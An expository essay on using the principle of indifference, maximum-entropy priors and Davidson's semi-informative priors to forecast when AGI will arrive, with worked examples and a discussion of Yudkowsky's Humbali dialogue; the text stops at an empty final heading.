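# The principle of indifference and maximum-entropy priors in AGI timeline forecasting

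## How to turn ignorance about a date into probabilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Plans that depend on when it arrives need a probability for each period, such as the next ten years and the ten years after that. How should someone who knows little about the arrival date assign these probabilities?

A *prior* is the probability distribution that a person holds before taking a given body of evidence into account. There are two rules for choosing a prior when a forecaster knows almost nothing. Under the principle of indifference, the forecaster gives possibilities equal probability when nothing known favours one over another. Under the principle of maximum entropy, a twentieth-century generalisation, the forecaster chooses the most spread-out distribution that agrees with what is known. Both rules work well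 for dice and cards but are harder to apply to dates, mainly because the forecaster has to decide what "spread out" means for time.

### Equal ignorance, equal probability

Following the philosopher Ian Hacking, van Fraassen's *Indifference* (1989) traces the first theoretical discussion of the idea to a memorandum Leibniz wrote in 1678. The best-known statement is from Laplace, who in 1814 defined the probability of an event as the number of cases that favour it divided by the total number of possible cases, provided that the cases are "equally possible", meaning that we are equally undecided about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* explains that Laplace was a determinist and took probability to measure human ignorance of causes.

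The definition looks circular, since it is hard to see what "equally possible" could mean except "equally probable". John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its present name in 1921 but criticized it, stated it in terms of reasons: if we know of no reason to assert one alternative rather than another, the alternatives are equally probable relative to that knowledge. This version may also be circular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), because judging that the evidence for several outcomes is balanced seems to already require a judgement of probability.

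None of this matters much for a shuffled deck. Someone who knows nothing about the order of the cards could swap the names of any two, such as the queen of hearts and the four of clubs, without changing the problem. Because the problem is unchanged, those two cards must have the same probability of being on top. This holds for every pair, so all 52 probabilities are equal, and since they add up to 1, each is 1/52. In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) sets out this proof for any finite list of outcomes.

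The first problem with applying indifference to dates is that the probabilities depend on how time is divided. If the two options are that AGI arrives before 2050 or that it doesn't, indifference gives each a probability of 1/2. Splitting the second option into "between 2050 and 2100" and "after 2100 or never" lowers the probability of AGI before 2050 to 1/3. Keynes gave a similar example of a man who comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain. The probability that he comes from France is 1/3, or 1/2 if Ireland and Great Britain are grouped as the British Isles.

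No probability distribution can give every future year the same probability, although dividing time into single years looks less arbitrary. The probabilities must add up to 1, but there are infinitely many years, so the total is zero if each year gets probability zero and infinite if each gets the same positive probability, however small. Equal positive weight on every future year is therefore an *improper prior*, a weighting whose total is infinite.

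### Maximum entropy

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, defended a more flexible rule, which the same physicist had put forward in 1957. It uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, an outcome that is certain has entropy 0, and a fair die has entropy log 6, about 1.79, which is the maximum for six outcomes. Jaynes's rule is to write down what one knows as constraints on the probabilities and then choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that satisfy the constraints. This distribution is called the maximum-entropy prior. If one knows only a finite list of possible outcomes, it is the flat distribution, so the principle of indifference is a special case of Jaynes's rule.

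*The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014) describes a dice problem that Jaynes invented to illustrate the method. Suppose we know only that a die's throws average 4.5, whereas a fair die's would average 3.5. Many distributions have this average. One puts half the probability on four and half on five, but its entropy is only 0.69, and it gives a six zero probability even though the average doesn't rule one out. Maximising entropy under the constraint makes each face more probable than the one below it by a constant factor, which must be about 1.45 to give an average of 4.5. The probabilities of one to six are then roughly 0.054, 0.079, 0.114, 0.165, 0.240 and 0.347, with an entropy of 1.61.

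Jaynes justified choosing the most spread-out candidate distribution by counting the ways each set of frequencies can come about. Among all sequences of a thousand die throws that average 4.5, the maximum-entropy frequencies can come about in the most ways. Frequencies whose entropy is just 0.01 lower can come about in roughly 22,000 times fewer ways.

*Why maximize entropy?* (Doyle, 1982) defends the maximum-entropy choice without relying on repeated throws. It describes a game in which a forecaster who knows the constraint names a distribution, an adversary then picks the true distribution subject to the same constraint, and a neutral party draws an outcome from the true distribution. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability they gave that outcome and its starting probability. For the die, naming the maximum-entropy probabilities scores about 0.18 on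 average whatever the adversary does, and no other choice guarantees as much. A forecaster who gave four and five a probability of one half each would face an unlimited loss the first time a six came up.

Neither argument helps with choosing the constraint. In an online discussion called *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, one commenter imagines recording that 40 throws out of 100 came up one or two, instead of recording the average. Maximum entropy then gives 20% to each of those faces and 15% to each of the other four, unlike the rising series above. The two records could not describe the same set of throws, since a die that shows one or two 40% of the time averages at most 4.4, but the example still shows that the probabilities depend on which statistic is recorded. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, is harsher, calling the practice of setting expected values equal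 to observed ones "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory" and saying that the method works in physics as a short cut for exact calculations about very large collections of particles.

That objection applies to AGI forecasts. An average of 4.5 can come from many throws of a die, but nobody has a series of AGI arrivals to average. A forecaster who uses "the expected wait is 30 years" is therefore using an opinion, their own or someone else's. Jaynes's method still works with this input, because he required only that one could check any proposed distribution against the information, and an expected wait meets that requirement. But the resulting distribution is still that opinion, with the method filling in the probabilities it left unspecified.

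### One fact about the wait

Let t be the number of years until AGI, assuming it eventually arrives. If equal stretches of time are weighted equally, the resulting probabilities depend heavily on which single fact the forecaster has.

Someone who knows only that AGI will arrive within 100 years gets a uniform distribution, with a 1% probability for each year. The median arrival date is 50 years away.

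If a forecaster assumes a mean wait of 30 years and sets no upper limit, the maximum-entropy distribution is exponential, with density (1/30)e^(−t/30) for a wait of t years. The median is 30 × ln 2, or about 21 years, which is below the mean because a small chance of very long waits pulls the mean up. About 28% of the probability lies in the first ten years and about 4% beyond a century. If AGI has not yet arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next year is always about 3.3%.

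A median of 30 years sounds like much the same information as a mean of 30 years, yet on its own, with no upper limit, it gives no answer at all. Half the probability must fall in the first 30 years, and entropy is highest if it lies there evenly. The other half must fall later, but how much later? Spread it evenly over a further L years and the total entropy is

H = log 2 + ½ log 30 + ½ log L

which grows without limit as L does. Whatever distribution the forecaster writes down, a more spread-out one exists with the later half thinned over a longer stretch of future. A fixed mean prevents this, since moving probability to remote centuries raises the mean. The median stays put however far out the later half goes.

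Setting an upper limit makes an answer possible again, but the answer is odd. With a median of 30 years and a limit of 100, each of the first 30 years gets a probability of 1.67% and each later year gets 0.71%. The annual probability therefore falls by more than half at the median, for reasons unrelated to AI. If the limit is 1,000 years instead, each year after the median gets only 0.05%.

### What counts as even

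So far a year has counted the same wherever it falls. That was a choice, and the formula for H hides it. Jaynes pointed out that simply replacing the sum by an integral over a continuous quantity gives a number that changes when one measures the quantity differently, for example by the logarithm of time instead of time. The expression that stays the same is

H = −∫ p(t) log( p(t) / m(t) ) dt

where m(t) is the *base measure*, the weighting of possibilities that counts as even. Entropy is always relative to some such measure. If a forecaster knows the range of t and nothing else, the maximum-entropy prior is just m(t), scaled so that the total is 1.

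The AI researcher David Dalrymple applied this point to AGI dates in a reply to Humbali, a character in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue who invokes maximum entropy against a confident forecast. Dalrymple suggested calling the rule "the principle of minimum updating" because it moves the forecaster from the base measure to the nearest distribution that fits the facts. With no facts to fit, a maximum-entropy prior is exactly as sensible as the base measure. Doyle's game also depends on a starting distribution that somebody has to supply, since the payments are relative to it.

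Two base measures are natural for waiting times. One gives equal weight to each year and produces a uniform prior. The other gives equal weight to each doubling of the wait and produces a *log-uniform* prior, in which 1 to 10 years counts for as much as 10 to 100. On a range of 1 to 100 years the uniform prior has its median at 50.5 years and puts 9% on arrival by year 10. The log-uniform prior has its median at 10 years and puts 50% there. The ends of the range matter too, and they matter differently for the two priors:

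| Range of possible waits | Uniform: median | Uniform: by year 10 | Log-uniform: median | Log-uniform: by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 years | 50.5 years | 9% | 10 years | 50% |
| 1 to 1,000 years | 500.5 years | 0.9% | 32 years | 33% |
| 1 month to 100 years | 50 years | 10% | 2.9 years | 68% |

A uniform prior depends on the longest wait the forecaster allows. A log-uniform prior also depends on the shortest, and hardly anyone has strong views on whether that should be a year or a month. The change of measure also removes the one clean result for an unlimited future, that a known mean determines a single maximum-entropy distribution. With equal weight per doubling, a forecaster who fixes the mean at 30 years can keep raising the entropy by spreading probability over shorter and shorter waits, down to hours and seconds, so there is no maximum.

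This problem is old. At the end of the nineteenth century, Joseph Bertrand published a series of paradoxes in which indifference gives several answers to one question. Van Fraassen's cube factory is the simplest version. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. How probable is it that a cube has an edge shorter than 1 cm? If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is 1/2. But such a cube also has a face area under 1 square cm and a volume under 1 cubic cm. If all areas up to the maximum of 4 square cm are equally likely, the answer is 1/4, and if all volumes up to the maximum of 8 cubic cm are equally likely, it is 1/8.

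The cube example also applies to AGI dates. Over the same range of 1 to 100 years, indifference over the wait gives a 9% probability of arrival by year 10, and indifference over the logarithm of the wait gives 50%. A third forecaster might spread probability evenly over speed, the reciprocal of the wait, which gives 91% and a median wait of about two years.

### Whether symmetry can choose the measure

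Jaynes knew of this difficulty and thought it could be solved. He thought we should be indifferent between problems rather than between events. If two problems come with the same prior information, they should get the same prior probabilities, so any change that turns a problem into an equivalent one restricts what the prior can be. With the deck, these changes are swaps of names. For continuous quantities, Jaynes looked for other changes of this kind.

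In one of Jaynes's examples, events happen at random at a constant average rate λ, and an observer has no idea whether the time scale is seconds or centuries. A second observer, equally ignorant, has a watch that runs at a different speed, so every rate they measure is multiplied by a factor q. Jaynes argues that the two must use the same function f for their priors because they are in the same state of knowledge. Since they are also describing the same events, f must satisfy f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q, and only a density proportional to 1/λ does. If one treats AGI as the first such event and averages over the unknown rate, the waiting time has a density proportional to 1/t, which is the log-uniform weighting.

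If the observers had instead been ignorant of location, so that shifting everything earlier or later made no difference, the same method would have given equal weight to each year. Jaynes therefore held that a positive quantity should get a log-uniform prior only if it acts as a scale in the problem at hand. Both weightings are improper on an unlimited range, and Jaynes granted that complete ignorance of scale is an idealisation, since no one's problem stays the same when stretched from the size of an atom to that of a galaxy. He meant the measure as a first step, to which a forecaster would then add real information through maximum entropy.

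Norton objects to the step with the two watches. If one observer counts in minutes and the other in seconds, each can know that the first will always get a number sixty times smaller, so the two are not in the same state of knowledge. Jaynes needed more than the plausible assumption that so small a difference should not matter. Norton also gives a case where the symmetry is perfect and indifference still fails. A glass holds wine and water, with at most twice as much of either as of the other. Spreading probability evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water, but spreading it evenly over the ratio of wine to water gives a 2/3 chance that there is more wine.

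For AGI, the more serious problem is that dates lack the symmetry that would justify treating them alike. Swapping the names of shuffled cards leaves the problem unchanged, but Dalrymple observes that reversing the order of the years does not give an equivalent situation. Shifting every date by a millennium changes the situation too. A forecaster who claims to know nothing about AGI still knows that people are trying to build it now, which matters differently for the 2030s than for the 9030s. Putting an enormous but finite limit on the future makes the probabilities sum to 1 but does not create the missing symmetry. The log-uniform prior does little better, because time scales are not interchangeable either: stretching a wait of ten years to ten thousand changes who is doing the research and whether anyone is.

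Philosophers disagree about how much of the principle to keep. Van Fraassen considers it "clearly settled" that indifference cannot single out a unique probability, but he acknowledges its successes, such as Buffon's needle. Assuming that all distances and angles are equally likely, a needle dropped on a floor ruled with parallel lines two needle-lengths apart has a 1/π chance, about 32%, of crossing a line. Experiments agree very well with this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the behaviour of particles as a counterexample. Treating arrangements as equally likely fits photons under one way of counting them, electrons under another, and no known particle under a third, and physicists had to discover which count applied to which particles.

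The same entry nonetheless offers a modest defence of the principle. If a prize is behind one of three doors, the chance of picking the right one is 1/3, and it would be perverse to worry about other ways of describing the options. On this view, Bertrand's paradoxes show the principle's limits, and we should be careful not to apply it too widely. That seems right, but it rules out using the principle for AGI dates, because years are not an obvious set of equal alternatives in the way that three doors are.

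Some critics conclude that a person in complete ignorance should have no precise probabilities, or should hold a range that may run from 0 to 1. Norton keeps the principle of indifference but drops the assumption that a probability distribution can represent ignorance. In Norton's state of complete ignorance, every outcome that might or might not happen gets the same degree of belief, and so does each of its parts. "AGI by 2040" and "AGI by 2090" would therefore get the same degree of belief, even though the first cannot come true without the second. This avoids the paradoxes, but it doesn't help a planner choose which date to prepare for.

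## Does doubting a forecast make AGI later?

People also use maximum entropy to criticise forecasts that somebody already holds. Humbali does this in Yudkowsky's dialogue, where Yudkowsky appears under his own name as a critic of Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra forecast "transformative AI", a milestone close to AGI, from estimates of biological computation. *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky won't name a median arrival date of his own, but he concedes that his behaviour seems to reveal one well before 2050. Humbali argues that he should therefore move his forecast later:

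1. Yudkowsky puts more probability than Open Philanthropy on the years before 2050, so on average he packs more probability into each year in which AGI might arrive.
2. His distribution therefore has lower entropy.
3. He might be wrong, and to the extent that he is, he should move his distribution towards maximum entropy.
4. That means a later median, closer to Open Philanthropy's.

Humbali thinks the possibility of a mistake in Yudkowsky's reasoning is enough by itself to move the date, though he hasn't found one. Yudkowsky wrote both parts, and he has the two sides agree that Open Philanthropy never endorsed this argument, so refuting it doesn't weaken Bio Anchors.

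### The 50,000-year forecast

Yudkowsky answers with a forecast that has far more entropy than anyone's in the debate. He supposes that someone's median arrival date is 50,000 years away, perhaps because our species has gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI and might need about as long again. Humbali considers this person very unconfident, and even a little too unconfident, since we do know something about how people might build AGI. Yudkowsky then points out that a median so far away tends to imply 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive within 1,000 years. Humbali admits he would call anyone who said this overconfident.

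The 99% is slightly too high. If 50,000 years have passed and the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait, the chance of waiting at least another 1,000 years is 50,000/51,000, or 98.0%. An exponential distribution with a median of 50,000 years gives 98.6%. The objection doesn't depend on the difference, since a 2% chance of AGI in the next millennium is still a very confident forecast.

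Anyone who spreads their probability for AGI's arrival over tens of thousands of years puts almost none of it on the next century, so they are nearly certain that AGI won't arrive in the period people care about.

Humbali then changes his position. He now says that a forecast spread over the next century with a median of 30 years is about as uncertain as anyone could be, because a later median would mean declaring that AGI probably won't come within 30 years and an earlier one would mean declaring that it probably will. A 50% probability is indeed the most uncertain answer to whether AGI arrives within 30 years, but a forecaster with a median of ten years is just as uncertain about whether it arrives within ten. One reader of the dialogue noted that when two forecasts have different medians, each is less certain than the other about whether AGI arrives by its own median date. For example,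 Bio Anchors gave a 90% probability that AGI would not arrive by 2031, while someone with a median of 2031 would have given 50%.

Humbali's new forecast also doesn't have the highest possible entropy. Over a range of 100 years, the flat distribution has the highest entropy, log 100, or about 4.61. A distribution over the same range with a median of 30 years can have an entropy of at most 4.52.

Yudkowsky adds to his counterexample that it is easy to worry about being wrong, but much harder to tell in which direction one is probably wrong. He grants that he could be wrong in either direction around his own median. Humbali refuses to count this as humility. The dialogue contains no general account of what a forecaster should do with such doubts, but several of its readers tried to supply one.

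### More entropy without a later date

Dalrymple thinks Humbali confuses a base measure with a prior, in both directions. At first Humbali treats equal weight per year as the only standard of entropy, which makes it his prior without any argument for it. When the 50,000-year forecast embarrasses him, he judges everyone else's confidence against the prior he already had, which came largely from the people around him. Dalrymple considers the second move less honest but easier to make coherent. A community could penalize its members for departing from some social median, for example by making them bet, but "unconfident" would then mean "close to what the others think", and no theorem about entropy would support that definition.

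Even if we let Humbali treat all years equally, an early median doesn't imply low entropy. A forecast that spreads half its probability evenly over the next 10 years and the other half evenly over the 490 years after that has a median of 10 years and an entropy of about 4.94. That is more entropy than the flat century has, with its median of 50 years. Another reader described how to do the same to Bio Anchors by taking some of the probability from the peak around 2050 and spreading it over the next few years, where Cotra thought AGI unlikely. The new forecast has more entropy, looks less confident, and puts AGI earlier.

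Real forecasts with early medians can be wide too. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) discusses the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading advocate of short timelines. For AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median is 2030, but his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, yet gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

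Becoming less sure can also bring the median closer. If a forecaster first spreads probability evenly over waits of 20 to 40 years, then widens the range to 0 to 50 years, still spread evenly, the entropy rises from 3.00 to 3.91. But the median falls from 30 years to 25, because the wider range adds 20 years at the near end and only 10 at the far end.

Widening the forecast in this example can also move the doubter further from a less confident colleague, whereas Humbali thinks the doubter should end up nearer. If the colleague's forecast is spread evenly over 20 to 80 years, with an entropy of 4.09 and a median of 50 years, turning the doubter's original forecast into the colleague's requires moving probability by 20 years on average. After the widening, it requires 25. The reader who compared yes-or-no questions made the general point that two forecasts can both have high entropy and still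 disagree about nearly everything, since each may be spread over years to which the other gives little probability.

One better reason to expect doubt to favour later dates is that AGI can't arrive in the past. Another reader began with someone almost certain of a single day in 2030 and supposed that doubt spreads the probability equally in both directions. The median then stays where it was until the earlier half starts to reach the present. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in exactly ten years and blurs that date with a bell curve, folding back into the future whatever lands in the past. If the curve has a standard deviation of 5 years, the median is still 10 years away. A standard deviation of 10 years moves the median to 10.5 years, 20 moves it to 15.2, and 50 moves it to 34.4. A reply compared the process to heat spreading along a rod insulated at one end, and noted that the median keeps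 moving later as long as the spreading continues.

So Humbali could say that extreme doubt pushes an early forecast later even when the doubt has no direction. But this result also depends on measuring time in equal years. If the forecaster thinks the wait is as likely to be twice as long as half as long, and as likely to be ten times as long as a tenth as long, the median stays at ten years however great the doubt becomes. Blurring the date by ratios never pushes any probability into the past, so ruling out past dates doesn't change the forecast. The idea of doubt doesn't settle whether to blur by years or by ratios.

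### What to fall back on

Several readers objected to an earlier step in Humbali's argument. They said that a probability distribution already expresses uncertainty, so someone who has thought about the ways they could be wrong has presumably included them, and without new evidence there is nothing to adjust. One reader added that the demand can be repeated forever, because if "you might be wrong" justifies making a forecast less certain, it also justifies doing the same to the less certain forecast. If the forecaster moves a fifth of the way to some other distribution each time, the original forecast has only 11% of the weight after ten rounds, although nobody has learned anything about AI.

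This is right about a forecast that already takes everything into account, but many forecasts don't. Someone may work out a date from a particular model of AI progress and only afterwards ask how far to trust the model. Their doubt is new, and they need to know how it should change their forecast.

Another reader considered where the forecaster's mistake might be. The forecaster may have misread the evidence. Correcting that means undoing an update and returning to the prior, which often raises entropy but doesn't always. For example, someone who believes they saw an object fall upwards will be unsure what a dropped phone will do, but will be almost certain again once they learn it was a trick. Or the forecaster may have misjudged how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. The correction then depends on the direction of the error, and if the forecaster knew of a regular bias, they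 would already have allowed for it.

The reader thinks that by far the most common mistake is considering too few hypotheses. This does call for wider error bars, because what happens tends to be something nobody had pictured. But the wider bars are there to make room for such surprises, and one can often say something about those in advance. The reader agrees with Yudkowsky that the first method to work will probably use computation so differently from a brain that comparisons with the brain won't matter, and that AGI is therefore likely to arrive earlier than Bio Anchors suggests. That claim is disputable, but if it is correct, admitting that one hasn't thought of everything is a reason for an earlier date than Cotra's.

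The forecaster doesn't fall back on maximum entropy in any of these cases. The reader's own starting point is a simplicity prior, which gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The reason is that we could not learn otherwise. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then the chance of another head is still 50% after 99 heads in a row, whereas with a prior that favours simple rules we would soon suspect a two-headed coin. This is a good argument against treating all possibilities alike, but it doesn't produce a date for AGI. The reader never says what a simplicity prior implies about AGI, and two people could easily disagree about which account of its arrival is simpler.

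### Mixing in some doubt

The effect of the fallback is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a model of AI progress spreads probability evenly over the next 20 years, and the forecaster trusts it only 80%. The remaining 20% goes to a fallback distribution, which is what they would believe if the model were worthless. Here is the result for three fallbacks, with entropy measured per year:

| Forecast | Median | 90th percentile | Entropy |
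|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 10 years | 18 years | 3.00 |
| With 20% on a uniform prior, 0 to 100 years | 11.9 years | 50 years | 3.66 |
| With 20% on a log-uniform prior, 1 to 100 years | 10 years | 19.3 years | 3.33 |
| With 20% on a log-uniform prior, 1 month to 100 years | 9.2 years | 18.7 years | 3.19 |

Entropy rises in all three cases, as Humbali would expect, but the median moves later in the first, doesn't change in the second and moves earlier in the third. The amount of doubt is the same in each case, and someone might choose any of the three fallback priors on the grounds of ignorance.

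The table follows from the rule that the median of a mixture always lies between the medians of its two parts. Doubt therefore moves a forecast later only if the fallback has the later median. The uniform prior's median is 40 years later than the model's, but the log-uniform prior over 1 to 100 years has the same median as the model, so mixing it in leaves the median unchanged. One reader imagined a world in which everyone had always assumed AGI was five years away. Someone there who had reasoned their way to a later date, then lost faith in the argument, would have to move their forecast earlier.

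The same reasoning applies to sceptics about AGI. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly over waits of 40 to 80 years has a median of 60 years. If they give 20% weight to a uniform distribution over the next 100 years, their median falls to about 59. Humbali aims his argument only at people with short timelines, but anyone who accepts his fallback and expects AGI more than 50 years from now should move their forecast earlier.

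There is also a limit to how far doubt can move a median. With 80% on the 20-year model, the median of the mixture stays between 7.5 and 12.5 years with any fallback. It can't be later than 12.5 years because by then the model alone has supplied half of the total probability. The upper percentiles have no such limit. If the fallback is an exponential distribution with a median of 50,000 years, the mixture's median is 12.5 years and its 90th percentile is 50,000. For planning, moderate doubt about a short forecast therefore changes the forecast for the next decade only modestly. The model alone gives a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, and the mixture gives at least 40% whatever the fallback is. How long the wait might be if the model fails depends almost entirely on the fallback.

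So Humbali is right about one common case. Doubting a model should move a forecaster's median later if that median is early, they haven't yet allowed for the chance that the model is wrong, and their fallback forecast, the one they would make without the model, is later. Many people with short timelines may be in this position. But the later date comes from the fallback, and a forecaster needs a reason to accept the fallback beyond its wide spread.

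Ord instead recommends a broad distribution because well-informed people who have studied the question still disagree, and many of them have broad distributions themselves. He suggests that one could do much worse than to mix the forecasts of three experts with very different medians. His own median is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His argument assumes that the experts' opinions are informative, which a critic could deny. But it doesn't need a neutral way to divide up time, and it would equally support an earlier date if the experts expected one.

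## How to build a prior from decades without AGI

One possible fallback is to build a prior from the fact that people have tried for decades to build AGI and have not yet succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field of AI. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort went into AI research each year and whether AGI had arrived. They know how other ambitious technologies have fared, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson calls the forecast they should make a *semi-informative prior*. His definition of AGI also requires that the software cost no more than a human doing the same work.

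### Sixty-four failures

In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial that produces AGI with an unknown probability p, which stays the same from year to year. Laplace studied the same problem for sunrises and expressed ignorance by giving every value of p between 0 and 1 equal weight. This applies the principle of indifference to the yearly chance of success instead of the date AGI arrives.

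The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so a run of failures shifts weight towards small values of p. After n failures the density for p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, where the factor n + 1 makes the total equal 1. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this density:

∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives the rule for successes, where the chance that a run of n successes continues is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and notes that this chance never reaches 1. Likewise, no number of failures brings the chance of AGI to zero.

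Davidson counts 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance of AGI in 2021 is 1/66. The chance of another failure is 65/66 in 2021, 66/67 in 2022 and so on. Multiplying these fractions over the 16 years to the end of 2036 gives 65/81, so the chance of AGI by then is 16/81, or about 20%.

Other priors over p are equally defensible expressions of ignorance. The statistician Harold Jeffreys recommended one with more weight near 0 and 1, which lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 11%. Under the Haldane prior, which weights those extremes even more heavily, a single year without AGI makes a forecaster certain that it will never arrive. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) treats the disagreement between Laplace's answer and Jeffreys's as a reason to doubt both.

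Davidson's main objection to Laplace's rule is that it would have been too optimistic in 1956. With one-year trials and no failures yet, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that quickly, and a forecast that starts out so optimistic is still too optimistic after 64 failures. The chance of AGI in the first ten years also depends on the length of a trial. It is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly ones.

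Davidson gives the example of a building that has been standing for a month. By Laplace's reasoning we should expect it to stand for about another month, but we know most buildings last much longer.

### Choosing the first-trial probability

Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose the *first-trial probability* f, the chance of success in the first year of effort. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2. In Davidson's standard version, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1/(1/f + n). The same cancellation as before then gives the chance of success within m more trials:

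m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

With 64 failures and 16 years to go, the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is 8.9% if f is 1/100, 4.2% if it is 1/300 and 1.5% if it is 1/1000. However large f is, the chance can't exceed 16/80, or 20%. The failures thus rule out very high forecasts but hardly affect low ones. With f = 1/300, they reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concludes that decades of failure can't justify a chance much below 5% by 2036. Within this framework, anyone with a lower figure must have thought from the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

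Before any failures, the formula gives a 50% chance of success within 1/f − 1 years, so f = 1/300 means a median wait of 299 years from 1956. Choosing f to match a belief about the wait also keeps the length of a trial from changing the forecast. A forecaster who believes that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years would set f at 1/181 for yearly trials or 1/2,161 for monthly ones, and both give a 6.2% chance of AGI by 2036.

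Davidson favours values of f between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate, and thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. He relies on four comparison classes:

| Comparison class | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | Eleven successes took a median of 75 years, though the list omits failures | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic estimate 1/50 |
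| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | If there are ten, we should expect less than half of one per decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
| Developments that transformed work and society | There have been perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year | About 1/170 |

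He considers the ambitious technologies the most relevant class and the conjectures the least relevant, although the conjectures have the best data. He calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks one could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Hindsight is another difficulty, because anyone who chooses f today already knows that AGI didn't arrive in the twentieth century. If this knowledge leads them to choose a lower f, they count the same failures twice.

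Still, people who disagree about f can look at the history of technology, but no historical evidence could settle whether to give equal weight to each year or to each doubling. Davidson writes that the project made him less inclined to trust priors based on simplicity, symmetry or entropy maximization. He recommends basing a prior on broad comparison classes wherever possible.

### Counting effort instead of years

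Davidson's formula involves other choices, but they matter less when f is low. One is how quickly failures should lower the forecast. If the yearly chance starts at 1/100, 50 years without AGI reduce it to 1/150 in the standard version and to 1/200 in a version for someone less sure how hard AGI is. Davidson finds both reasonable. With f = 1/300, the faster adjustment lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

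The forecast also depends on the start date. One alternative to 1956 is 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a human brain's. Starting then raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% with f = 1/300, and from 8.9% to 12% with f = 1/100. Much earlier dates lower the chance drastically if every year counts equally. Starting in 5000 BC gives about 0.2%, and starting with the human species gives the 50,000-year forecast from Yudkowsky's dialogue. But technology advanced far more slowly in the ancient world. When Davidson weights years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts for only 139 to 220 modern years, and the chance with f = 1/300 is about 3%.

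The number of AI researchers has grown so much since 1956 that calendar years aren't equal trials. Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years so far. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort required. To set the starting chance, he assumes that the calendar-year version is right for a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year of AI research counts for about two and a half years in such a field. The 64 years to 2020 become about 160, and the 16 years to 2036 become about 40. With f = 1/300, this raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%.

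In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Davidson's central estimate then rises to about 15%. He expected many trials by 2036 because computation was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it. He also gives half the weight in this version to a late start date, which removes most of the earlier failures.

Davidson mixes these versions and then reduces the weight on those that made AGI likely before 2020. If a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000, a plain average gives a 9.5% chance of AGI by 2036. But 64 years of failure would be surprising if the first-trial probability were 1/10, so the weight on that value should fall from a third to 7%, which lowers the overall chance to 5.4%.

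He also sets aside some probability for AGI being impossible, which gives another argument against Laplace's rule, because a forecaster who uses it starts out more optimistic in 1956 but ends up far more pessimistic than one who starts with a lower first-trial probability. If a forecaster puts 20% on impossibility and 80% on Laplace's rule, after 64 failures they should be 94% sure that AGI is impossible, with only about a 1% chance of AGI by 2036. If they replace Laplace's 1/2 with 1/100, their probability of impossibility rises only to 29%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

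Davidson's final estimates combine all of these choices:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (yearly trials) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a start in 2000 instead of 1956 | None | 15% | 80% |
| Calendar-year version, starting weight | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Researcher-year version, starting weight | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Computation version, starting weight | 0% | 30% | 40% |
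| AGI is impossible, starting weight | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson chose the weights by intuition. Even his high estimate of the probability of AGI by 2100 is less than half the Bio Anchors estimate for transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), Davidson's central forecast reaches 10% only around 2044, and its median is later than 2100.

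### Six more years without AGI

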